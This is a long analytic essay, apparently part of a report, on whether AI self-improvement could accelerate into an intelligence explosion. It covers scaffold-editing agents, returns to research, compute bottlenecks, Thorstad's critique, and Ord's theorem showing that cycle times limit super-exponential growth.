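None of these agents changed the language model that wrote their edits. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which appeared in 2025, runs on Gemini models and helped slightly to speed up the training of later ones. It uses Gemini to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically, and builds on the best ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists two of its results inside Google. AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23 per cent, and it found a better way to schedule computing jobs, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide compute.

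Google DeepMind says the faster code cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. A 23 per cent speed-up cuts a program's running time by about 19 per cent, so this code must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of the training time, and AlphaEvolve could not have saved more than that however fast it made the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, ordinary progress saves 1 per cent of compute in about three days.

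AlphaEvolve thus closed a loop, but only on a small part of the process. The time saved is also not a recursive gain in Sunehag's sense, because a model that takes 1 per cent less time to train is no better at speeding up code than it would otherwise have been. Google could use the saved time for more training, but that would improve the next model's ability only slightly.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of uneven help to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model takes 100 days, and AI can speed up only half of the work. If AI doubles the speed of that half in every round, the total falls to 75 days, then 62.5, then 56.25, and never goes below 50. Progress looks rapid at first and then stalls, unless AI also begins to speed up the rest. Some parts also have low limits on how much faster they can get. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become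 at most twice as fast.

### Why a scaffold-only loop should level off

An agent that can change its scaffold but not its model can improve only up to a limit. The model has to think of each change and carry it out. A better scaffold helps the model use its abilities more fully, but there is less left to gain as the scaffold approaches the best one the model could use.

Cunningham and Shetty compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks the low apples quickly but cannot reach above a certain height. If people do not help, the share of apples left after x units of the agent's work is

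λe^(−rx) + (1 − λ)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and r is the rate at which the agent finds them. Suppose 60 per cent of the apples are within reach, and each round the agent picks half of the reachable ones that remain. After one round, 70 per cent of all the apples are left, after two rounds 55 per cent, and after three 47.5 per cent. The share never falls below 40 per cent, because the agent can't reach the rest. A second copy of the same agent would search the same low branches, so running two copies does not double the progress.

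The model assumes that the agent's ability to improve itself is fixed. However, some improvements may make further ones possible. A better editing tool, for instance, may let an agent make changes that it previously couldn't. The 11 points that the DGM gained from using its improved agents as editors suggest that such improvements exist. But if the language model stays the same, the agent will eventually run out of improvements of this kind that it can make or use.

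The experiments fit this expectation without proving it. The DGM's best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of 200 SWE-bench problems. The best human-designed open-source agent with results checked by the SWE-bench team solved 51 per cent of the same problems with the same Claude model. Engineers and the DGM searched in different ways but reached nearly the same score, as one would expect if the model set the limit. However, some commercial agents scored higher, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave it open whether more than 80 rounds would have helped. The HGM gained 16.7 percentage points when it started at 40 per cent, but only 8.2 when it started at 53.2 per cent, despite having ten times as many attempts in the second run. That run used a larger set of problems, though, so it needed more attempts to test each agent equally well.

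*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) applies a point about self-modifying programs to self-improving agents. A fixed program can do whatever a self-modifying one does, provided that the language model and other resources stay the same. This limits which problems an agent can solve at all, but not how quickly or how often it solves them, so it does not explain why scores should level off.

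A new language model can raise the limit. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the DGM's finished scaffold, the score on SWE-bench rose from 50 to 59.5 per cent without further self-editing. The scaffold still mattered, because the same model in the original scaffold solved only 19 per cent. The improvements carried over less well on Polyglot. When either of two other Claude models replaced the one used in the search, the final agent beat the starting agent by little more than one point. Some of the DGM's changes there probably suited one particular model.

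An agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its language model, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this for later because training is expensive. AI companies train new models regularly, so the limits of a loop that changes only the scaffold do not apply to them. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new model to bring a burst of improvements as it finds ones that its predecessor could not.

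That reach has grown quickly. In April 2026 they quoted the mathematician Terence Tao's view that AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". In September, Sunehag recounts, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours and produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents showed that solutions to the three-dimensional equations can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force.

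### Narrow and broad capabilities

A system that gets steadily better at improving AI might not get much better at other things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help make AI algorithms more efficient, and broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. A model could become very good at tasks in AI R&D benchmarks, such as making training code faster, and help build a successor that is even better at them, without either model being able to run a hospital.

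More efficient training would normally improve both narrow and broad capabilities, but it may help with broad ones less and less. A program can measure the speed of training code within minutes, so a model can practise on as many examples as its developers can afford. Good examples of running a hospital are scarce, and it may take years to learn whether a decision was right. Suppose each doubling of training efficiency adds 10 points to a model's narrow capabilities. Suppose also that the first doubling adds 10 points to its broad capabilities, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. After ten doublings, the narrow capabilities would have gained 100 points and the broad ones just under 20. The gap would keep growing even if the doublings came faster and faster.

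Under these assumptions, AI companies could see their own research accelerate while the rest of the economy changed much less. Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division "a strong simplification" and allow that progress could eventually spread to work that is harder to check. Even a narrow acceleration would have some wider effects, because the tasks that are easy to check include much of programming and mathematics.

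People who expect the gains to spread can argue that research skill is general. AI research involves noticing an odd result, thinking of possible explanations, designing an experiment to tell them apart, and deciding what to try next. Chemists and economists do the same. An AI that could do all of this might also work directly on its own weaknesses, for example by finding ways to learn from fewer examples or by helping experts write practice exercises. Sunehag notes that stronger models can help produce such exercises faster.

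The *Hyperagents* experiment gives this reply some support, since what the programs learned from reviewing papers and designing robot rewards also helped with grading mathematics. But they mostly carried over good record-keeping, and all of these tasks came with a score. Research also seems to involve separate skills, since current models are much better at running a series of scored experiments than at judging which research proposals are good.

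The disagreement is about how far AI research can go by optimising things that are easy to score. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that narrow capabilities could advance faster than broad ones, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. If such tasks are enough to keep AI improving, the gap between the two could become very large. If progress also needs deeper ideas, a narrow system will stop improving, and a system that keeps improving will need much of the general research skill that the reply describes.

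A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible offers limited evidence. By April 2026 entrants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records, and they credited AI systems with helping on four recent ones. Cunningham and Shetty describe two of these contributions, which applied standard programming techniques and saved about 1 per cent each. Muon, a new training method devised by people, saved 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Deeper ideas therefore mattered a great deal in this contest, though the AI systems used were weaker than today's.

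## Returns: whether successive gains grow or shrink

As a system improves itself, it gets better at finding improvements, but it also uses up the easy ones. The fourth step of the argument requires the system's ability to find improvements to grow at least as fast as the remaining ones get harder to find. Both believers and sceptics have tried to express this comparison of rates as a number.

### Bostrom's ratio

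Bostrom expressed the contest as a fraction in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit.

Bostrom supposed that a system working on itself supplies optimisation power in proportion to its intelligence, so a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort. The outcome then depends on what happens to recalcitrance. If the first doubling of intelligence takes a year, the later ones take:

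| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| stays the same | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| doubles | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, which is a finite-time singularity. In Bostrom's example, recalcitrance falls in this way. Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in that example doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

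Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall, based on the history of computing. He supposed that a system's capacity had doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with faster chips and better software, while the effort put into it stayed constant. The same effort would then have produced larger and larger gains, so recalcitrance must have halved with each doubling.

But the effort did not stay constant. Thorstad cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the research effort behind Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Recalcitrance was therefore rising, at least for chips. Thorstad also objects that doubling the transistors on a chip does not double a computer's intelligence. Neither objection refutes Bostrom's ratio, because it is little more than a definition, but the ratio can't be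 used to predict how recalcitrance will change.

### Flatline or explode

Yudkowsky thought the middle row of the table was the least likely. In *Hard Takeoff* he compared self-improvement to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, so that the income compounds instead of staying the same every year. Human progress already contains several such feedbacks, and an AI that rewrites its own thinking would add another. Yudkowsky concluded that the process should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM". A soft takeoff would require an "exactly right law of diminishing returns", a narrow range between the two outcomes that he called the soft takeoff keyhole.

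One reader called this a false dichotomy, since the growth rate in a compound-interest equation can take any value and no line divides fast from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could call a soft takeoff unlikely when he also doubted that mathematics could predict the process. He replied that an astronomer may be unable to predict an asteroid's exact path and still know that it will probably miss the Earth, because the Earth is a small target. Similarly, he argued, the speeds that seem moderate to people are a small part of all possible speeds.

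This is a fair answer to the second reader, but it assumes the speed could fall almost anywhere. The same reader pointed out that AI starts tied to human timescales, because people do the early work on it and build its parts. That makes moderate speeds more likely, at least at first.

Growth can also continue indefinitely without exploding, and this requires no fine tuning. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers the possibility that machine design resembles computer chess, where each further gain in skill takes far more computation than the last. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches roughly T × log T after time T. Going from 100 units of time to 200 then multiplies intelligence by about 2.3, only slightly more than the doubling that linear growth would give.

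By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the question as open and describing three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", exponentially more computing buys only steady gains. In an "intelligence combustion", AI becomes part of a world economy that already grows by reinvesting its discoveries, and growth gradually speeds up. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI reinvests its gains so productively that it far outpaces the economy. He still favoured the explosion, partly because of human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains were apparently not becoming drastically harder to find. Yudkowsky called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The argument is also about natural selection improving brains, and engineers improving neural networks may run out of good ideas at a different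 rate.

### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues reframe the question so that data could answer it. They replace intelligence with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles whenever developers find a way to reach the same capability with half the training compute. They ask how much faster new improvements arrive when A is 1 per cent higher and outside inputs, such as human labour and chips, are held fixed. This elasticity has two parts.

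The first part is self-feedback, s. Past discoveries affect later ones directly, by providing tools that make them easier or by using up the easy ones. The second part is the core loop. Higher efficiency produces more capable models from the same chips, and more capable models find improvements faster. Let c be the percentage rise in capability from 1 per cent more efficiency, and d the percentage rise in the rate of discovery from 1 per cent more capability. The effects multiply along the loop, so the total elasticity is

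E = s + c × d

Progress accelerates without outside help if E is greater than one. The threshold is one because the growth rate is the yearly improvement in A divided by A. If A rises by 1 per cent and the yearly improvement rises by only 0.8 per cent, the growth rate falls. If the elasticities stay constant, doubling A multiplies the yearly improvement by 2^E. The next doubling requires twice as large an increase in A, so it takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the last one.

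Suppose s is 0.4, c is 0.8 and d is 0.5. Then E is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. Now suppose that more capable models help research more than this, so that d is 0.9. E becomes 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12, and each doubling takes about 8 per cent less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the results in years are:

| E | Second doubling | Fifth | Tenth | First ten together |
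|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.74 | 3.48 | 20.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 7.1 |

With E at 1.12, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 12.5 years, though real systems would hit some limit first. With E at 0.8, efficiency is finite at any given time but still grows without bound, becoming a million times higher in about a century.

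Progress switches from slowing down to speeding up when d passes 0.75. A researcher who measured d as 0.7, give or take 0.1, would have a good estimate by the standards of this field but still could not predict whether progress would slow down or speed up, because that range includes values on both sides of 0.75.

Yudkowsky's keyhole is wider than the single value E = 1, the only one that gives perfectly steady growth forever. By the same arithmetic, if E is anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the tenth doubling, which brings the total rise in efficiency to a thousandfold, takes between about half as long and twice as long as the first. People living through growth in that range might not see anything they would call a flatline or an explosion.

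### The return to research

Nobody can observe s directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. Let p be the response of discovery to research effort and e the response of research effort to capability, so that d = p × e. The condition s + c × p × e > 1 then becomes

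p/(1 − s) × e × c > 1

The first term, the return to research, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when progress is steady. If efficiency doubles twice while effort doubles once, the return is 2.

Thorstad illustrates the claim that "ideas are getting harder to find" by comparing research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are hard to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. In these industries s is below one, and a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower percentage progress.

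An industry can have a high return to research even when its research effort has risen sharply. In the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, research effort on chips rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. That is a return of roughly 5 doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort. If chips could do their own research, and twice the capacity supplied twice the research effort, chip progress would accelerate. The rise in effort is therefore compatible with an explosion, although it is doubtful that twice the chips would do twice the research.

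Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies this reasoning to AI software. That assumption looks more reasonable here because, once AI can do all of AI research, a company that doubles its software's efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Eth and Davidson compared the rate of software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of human researchers, and found that software has probably improved faster. If so, the return would be above one, and progress would keep accelerating even without new chips.

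Counting only researchers probably overstates the return, though. AI companies have also bought far more chips for experiments over the same years, and those chips may account for some of the progress that the calculation attributes to people. Once AIs do the research, the number of researchers could rise quickly while the number of chips stayed the same.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models what would follow, taking into account the return to research, the initial boost from automation, the loss when many researchers work in parallel, and the distance to the best possible software. In a summary of the paper, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten at about 20 per cent. These figures are guesses informed by the model.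 Davidson and Houlden note that their work and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates of returns, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Those estimates are inconclusive. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" for the case above the threshold and "fizzle" for the case below it. Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe the published evidence on which case applies as imperfect and mixed across fields in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

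### Whether compute is a bottleneck

A company with a million AI researchers but no additional chips would be unable to test most of its ideas. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. More thought might let researchers choose better experiments or learn from smaller ones. Alternatively, every serious idea might eventually need a large test.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above one, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below one, the scarce input limits total research effort. The table shows how much that total rises if researchers multiply while compute stays fixed, assuming the two inputs start equally important. The last column applies the conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive for an explosion after full automation, written with s and p as before.

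| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | s + p > 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | s + p/2 > 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | s > 1 |

In the bottom row, even a million times as many researchers would not quite double the research effort. An explosion would then require s to exceed one, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

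They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies had needed compute and researchers in fixed proportions, the share of their budgets spent on people would have grown, because the compute for each person cost less and less. Instead, they used so much more compute that the share spent on people fell. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that compute is a good substitute for labour.

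Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw computation, because researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models, which have grown enormously. By this measure, the price of an experiment has risen faster than wages. Companies spent a larger share of their money on experiments as the price rose, presumably because they could not do without them. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

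The two estimates imply opposite answers, and the data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If this ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the error would not distort the estimates. But if the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly distorted, because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The ratio is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs.

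### A calibration from 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put the available numbers into their condition. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on this index.

They took the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They based c on the historical relation between training compute and the index, in which each doubling of compute goes with about 4.5 more points, and assumed that doubling efficiency has the same effect. With a return of 1, progress accelerates if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires about 15 per cent more research productivity for each point.

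The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were estimating that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

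Cunningham and colleagues think even the 9 per cent is too high. Staff probably overrate the help they get, and making people four times as productive does not quadruple research, since experiments also need chips. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

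The 15 per cent threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 per cent. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that it rises tenfold. On the other side, the surge in the use of coding models suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Threshold per point |
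|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7 per cent |
| 3 times | 10 times | 0.5 | 32 per cent |

With the second row's figures, an estimate of 9 per cent would already exceed the threshold. The calibration is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for showing that acceleration has not begun. Evidence from inside the AI companies, including METR's assessment, is more direct.

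Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate e, the response of research effort to capability, from budgets. An efficient company will spend more on whatever contributes more to research. So e should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by γ, which measures how far better models can replace more copies of a model. Older studies put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would need to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company has published its share, which Cunningham and colleagues think is still low. If the share keeps rising, e will rise too.

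### Thorstad's case and the replies to it

Most of the arguments so far concern whether progress would accelerate at all. Thorstad disputes a stronger claim, that acceleration would continue until machines were far beyond human intelligence. He thinks such growth would be so unusual that believing in it requires very strong evidence. Even mild diminishing returns become severe over many rounds. In the earlier example, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, so after ten doublings the next takes about four times as long as the first.

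As evidence that more intelligence brings proportionately more design ability, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He called the gap between them relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It also concerns Turing's talent for design, and many more intelligent people could not have done what he did.

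Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If that holds for intelligence in general, even exponential growth in intelligence would require resources to grow faster than exponentially.

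Believers can reply that they have already accounted for diminishing returns. The return to research measures how much progress comes from extra effort after the easy ideas have gone, and Eth and Davidson still found it to be above one. Thorstad himself notes that many models of explosive growth include diminishing returns. Whether growth is explosive depends on how steeply returns diminish, which examples from drugs and farming cannot show for AI.

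The argument about linear gains depends on which scale is used. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem because capability appears twice in their condition, once as a result of efficiency and once as a cause of research. Stretching the scale raises one elasticity and lowers the other by the same factor, so their product stays the same. Progress would accelerate if every doubling of efficiency more than doubled useful research, even if the gain in intelligence looked small on every test.

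This reply removes one reason to think acceleration is impossible, but it doesn't show that capability has the required effect on research. Thorstad's demand for evidence that acceleration would last also remains unanswered. Eth and Davidson measured returns from a period when people did the research, and their model extends those returns to software far more advanced than any in the data. Even Davidson and Houlden, who think an explosion is more likely than not to compress three years of progress into one year, give only about a one-in-five chance that it would compress ten years into one.

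Thorstad argues against the claim that intelligence will grow by several orders of magnitude. He could be right even if AI research speeds up sharply for a few years before slowing again, and such a short acceleration could still matter a great deal.

### Inputs that could run short

The elasticities can fall if some input fails to keep up. The most obvious such input is human labour. As long as AI cannot do all of the work, the part that still needs people limits how fast the whole can go. Research judgement could be such a part, since models still do worse at it than experienced people in some tests.

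Data may also be a limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data. Filtering the text a model learns from can bring a large gain, but only once. Practice exercises are more promising, because AI can help build more of them. Other researchers argue that algorithms have mostly improved by getting more out of the same data, in which case a shortage of data would matter less.

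Training compute can also limit progress if better algorithms help only on larger machines. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further adds nothing until the company gets more chips. This limit may be weaker than past progress makes it look, because companies that expected to have more compute every year had little reason to look for algorithms that work best on a fixed amount.

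More money can relieve some of these shortages. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips and data, which lead to better models. In the first worked example, where E was 0.8, the core loop contributes 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67, and acceleration requires a total above 1. If the revenue loops added more than 0.33, progress would accelerate. These loops are slower because companies have to build factories and power stations. The loops also depend on other people's consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

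### Why today's elasticity may not last

An elasticity measures the effect of a small change from the current state, and a self-improving system would soon leave that state. Suppose AI does all research, s is 0.6, p is 1, and σ is 0.5, as in the bottom row of the table on researchers and compute. Suppose also that each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. At first, 1 per cent more researchers add 0.5 per cent to research effort, so E is 1.1 and progress accelerates. The acceleration ends once the number of researchers has grown by half. When ten times as many researchers share the same chips, 1 per cent more of them add only about 0.09 per cent, so E is 0.69 and progress is slowing down. A forecast that held E at its initial value would have predicted a finite-time singularity.

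The error can also go the other way. While AI does only a small part of research, improving it has a small effect on the whole, so any measurement will come out low. As companies hand over more of the work, each further improvement in the models has a larger effect. This is why Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, even though their estimate for the past two years is well below the threshold.

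World population shows the risk of projecting such trends. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time its percentage growth rate was itself increasing. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the trend with a curve that became infinite in 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

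## Cycle time: how long each round takes and the growth that results

The calculation that gives infinitely many doublings in 12.5 years at an elasticity of 1.12 leaves out the time it takes to build a new system. It treats improvement as continuous, so every gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, a better training method helps researchers only after a company has used it to train a model, then tested and deployed that model. The fifth step of the argument, that rounds are short enough and inputs do not run out, depends partly on the length of this delay.

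### What continuous equations leave out

In the Forethought paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows how much the delay matters. A model by the roboticist Hans Moravec makes a simple example. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers create knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. If V is speed, these assumptions give, in suitable units,

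dV/dt = V²

Doubling the speed of computers therefore quadruples the rate at which their speed rises. If the speed V starts at 1 and time is measured in years, V is 2 after 0.5 years, 10 after 0.9 years, and infinite after one year.

Now suppose that new computers arrive once a year, and that each round adds the square of the current speed:

Vₙ₊₁ = Vₙ + Vₙ²

Speed rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, but it stays finite. Shorter rounds with proportionally smaller steps bring the result closer to the continuous one. After one year, speed is 2 with one round, 2.6 with two six-month rounds, and 6.1 with ten rounds, and it is infinite only if the rounds take no time.

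Larger gains do not change this. If every round takes the same amount of time, the loop has completed a finite number of rounds by any given date, and each has added a finite amount. The same is true if the time per round varies but never falls below some minimum.

A large company works on many improvements at once, so its progress may look smooth even if each improvement takes time to feed back into further progress. If that delay is six months, progress over the next six months depends only on levels of capability that AI has already reached. Those levels are finite, so capability will still be finite when the six months end, and the same reasoning applies to the six months after that.

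Continuous equations work well when the delay is very short. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, and the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. People often do not notice these steps. But many loops in AI development take months or years.

### Ord's theorem

Ord calls the length of a round its generation time. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and ΔAₙ the amount that the round adds to capability A. Ord proves that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if

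T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

When the generation times have a finite sum, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date. Capability then grows without limit by that date if the gains have an infinite sum. If the gains have a finite sum, capability has an upper limit no matter how many rounds there are. Only finitely many rounds finish by any date if the generation times have an infinite sum.

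If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. The total would pass every level by then, even if the gains shrank as in the earlier series of 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on.

No gain per round, however large, can produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after just over two years, a number with 620 digits. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, so there is no singularity. In another example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches a singularity after about 100.6 years, but in the first 50 years A gains only about 69. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will grow during any period people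 care about.

The theorem also shows why tracking capability's doubling time can be misleading. If every round takes a year, and capability doubles in the first, quadruples in the second and rises sixteenfold in the third, the average doubling time within a round falls from 12 months to 6 and then to 3. If this pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but a loop with year-long rounds can't produce a singularity.

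### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

Even without any delay, super-exponential growth does not always end in a singularity. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A

Dividing dA/dt by A gives the percentage growth rate, log A, which rises as A does, so growth is super-exponential. However, A never becomes infinite. If L stands for log A, then L rises at a rate of (1/A) × dA/dt, which equals L itself. L therefore grows exponentially, so it is finite at every date, and so is A.

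Doubling L squares A. In units where L doubles every year, a capability of 10 becomes 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. A never reaches infinity in a finite time, because that would take infinitely many squarings and each takes a year.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found nearly the same equation and noted that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. Ord suggests that if A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the total grows because they learn from one another, their combined output could be proportional to A log A. In continuous equations this is a narrow case, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily slow growth below it. But if rounds have a minimum length, no super-exponential growth leads to a singularity.

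### Solomonoff's example

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) was among the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that this rate of progress was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once machines could do the work, his equations reached infinity in anywhere from under five years to more than 21, depending on how much people spent on the machines. He warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down.

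Ord gives a simpler version, with the same numbers as Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about researchers who run on the computers they are improving. Speed starts at 1, and the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so speed becomes infinite at year 4. A variant assumes that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because people or robots have to make and install the chips.

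| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |

After the fourth doubling, at year 3.75, speed doubles every three months, so it grows by a steady sixteenfold a year. The three-month minimum removes the singularity, but growth is still far faster than the roughly 1.4-fold a year at the start.

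The example assumes that AI does all the work and that faster thinking shortens the whole round. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* explains why faster computers alone would do much less. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had far better computers, chips might double in capacity every 17 months instead of every 18, because slow computers were not what held them back.

Some economists reject any model in which knowledge becomes infinite. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, replied that such a model can still describe near-term growth accurately and fail only later. In the table, the model with no minimum cycle time is exactly right for 3.75 years, during which speed rises sixteenfold.

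Ord thinks real growth might follow a similar course. It would be exponential while people do the research, super-exponential while AI shortens the rounds, and exponential again at a much higher rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. Capability would eventually level off near some ceiling, such as the limit of silicon chips or neural networks. This assumes each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If the factor kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential even with rounds of fixed length.

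### How long the loops take

The loops in AI development differ enormously in length:

| What changes | Typical time for one round |
|---|---|
| An agent's scaffold | Seconds for an edit, hours with a full test |
| The training method of a small model | Minutes |
| The main training of a leading model | Months |
| The supply of chips, through new factories | Years |
| The technology for making chips | Up to decades |

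The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds of scaffold changes took about two weeks, roughly four hours per round. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that Andrej Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes. According to OODA Loop's extract from the article, an agent was looking for better ways to train a small language model and found 20, or about one every two and a half hours.

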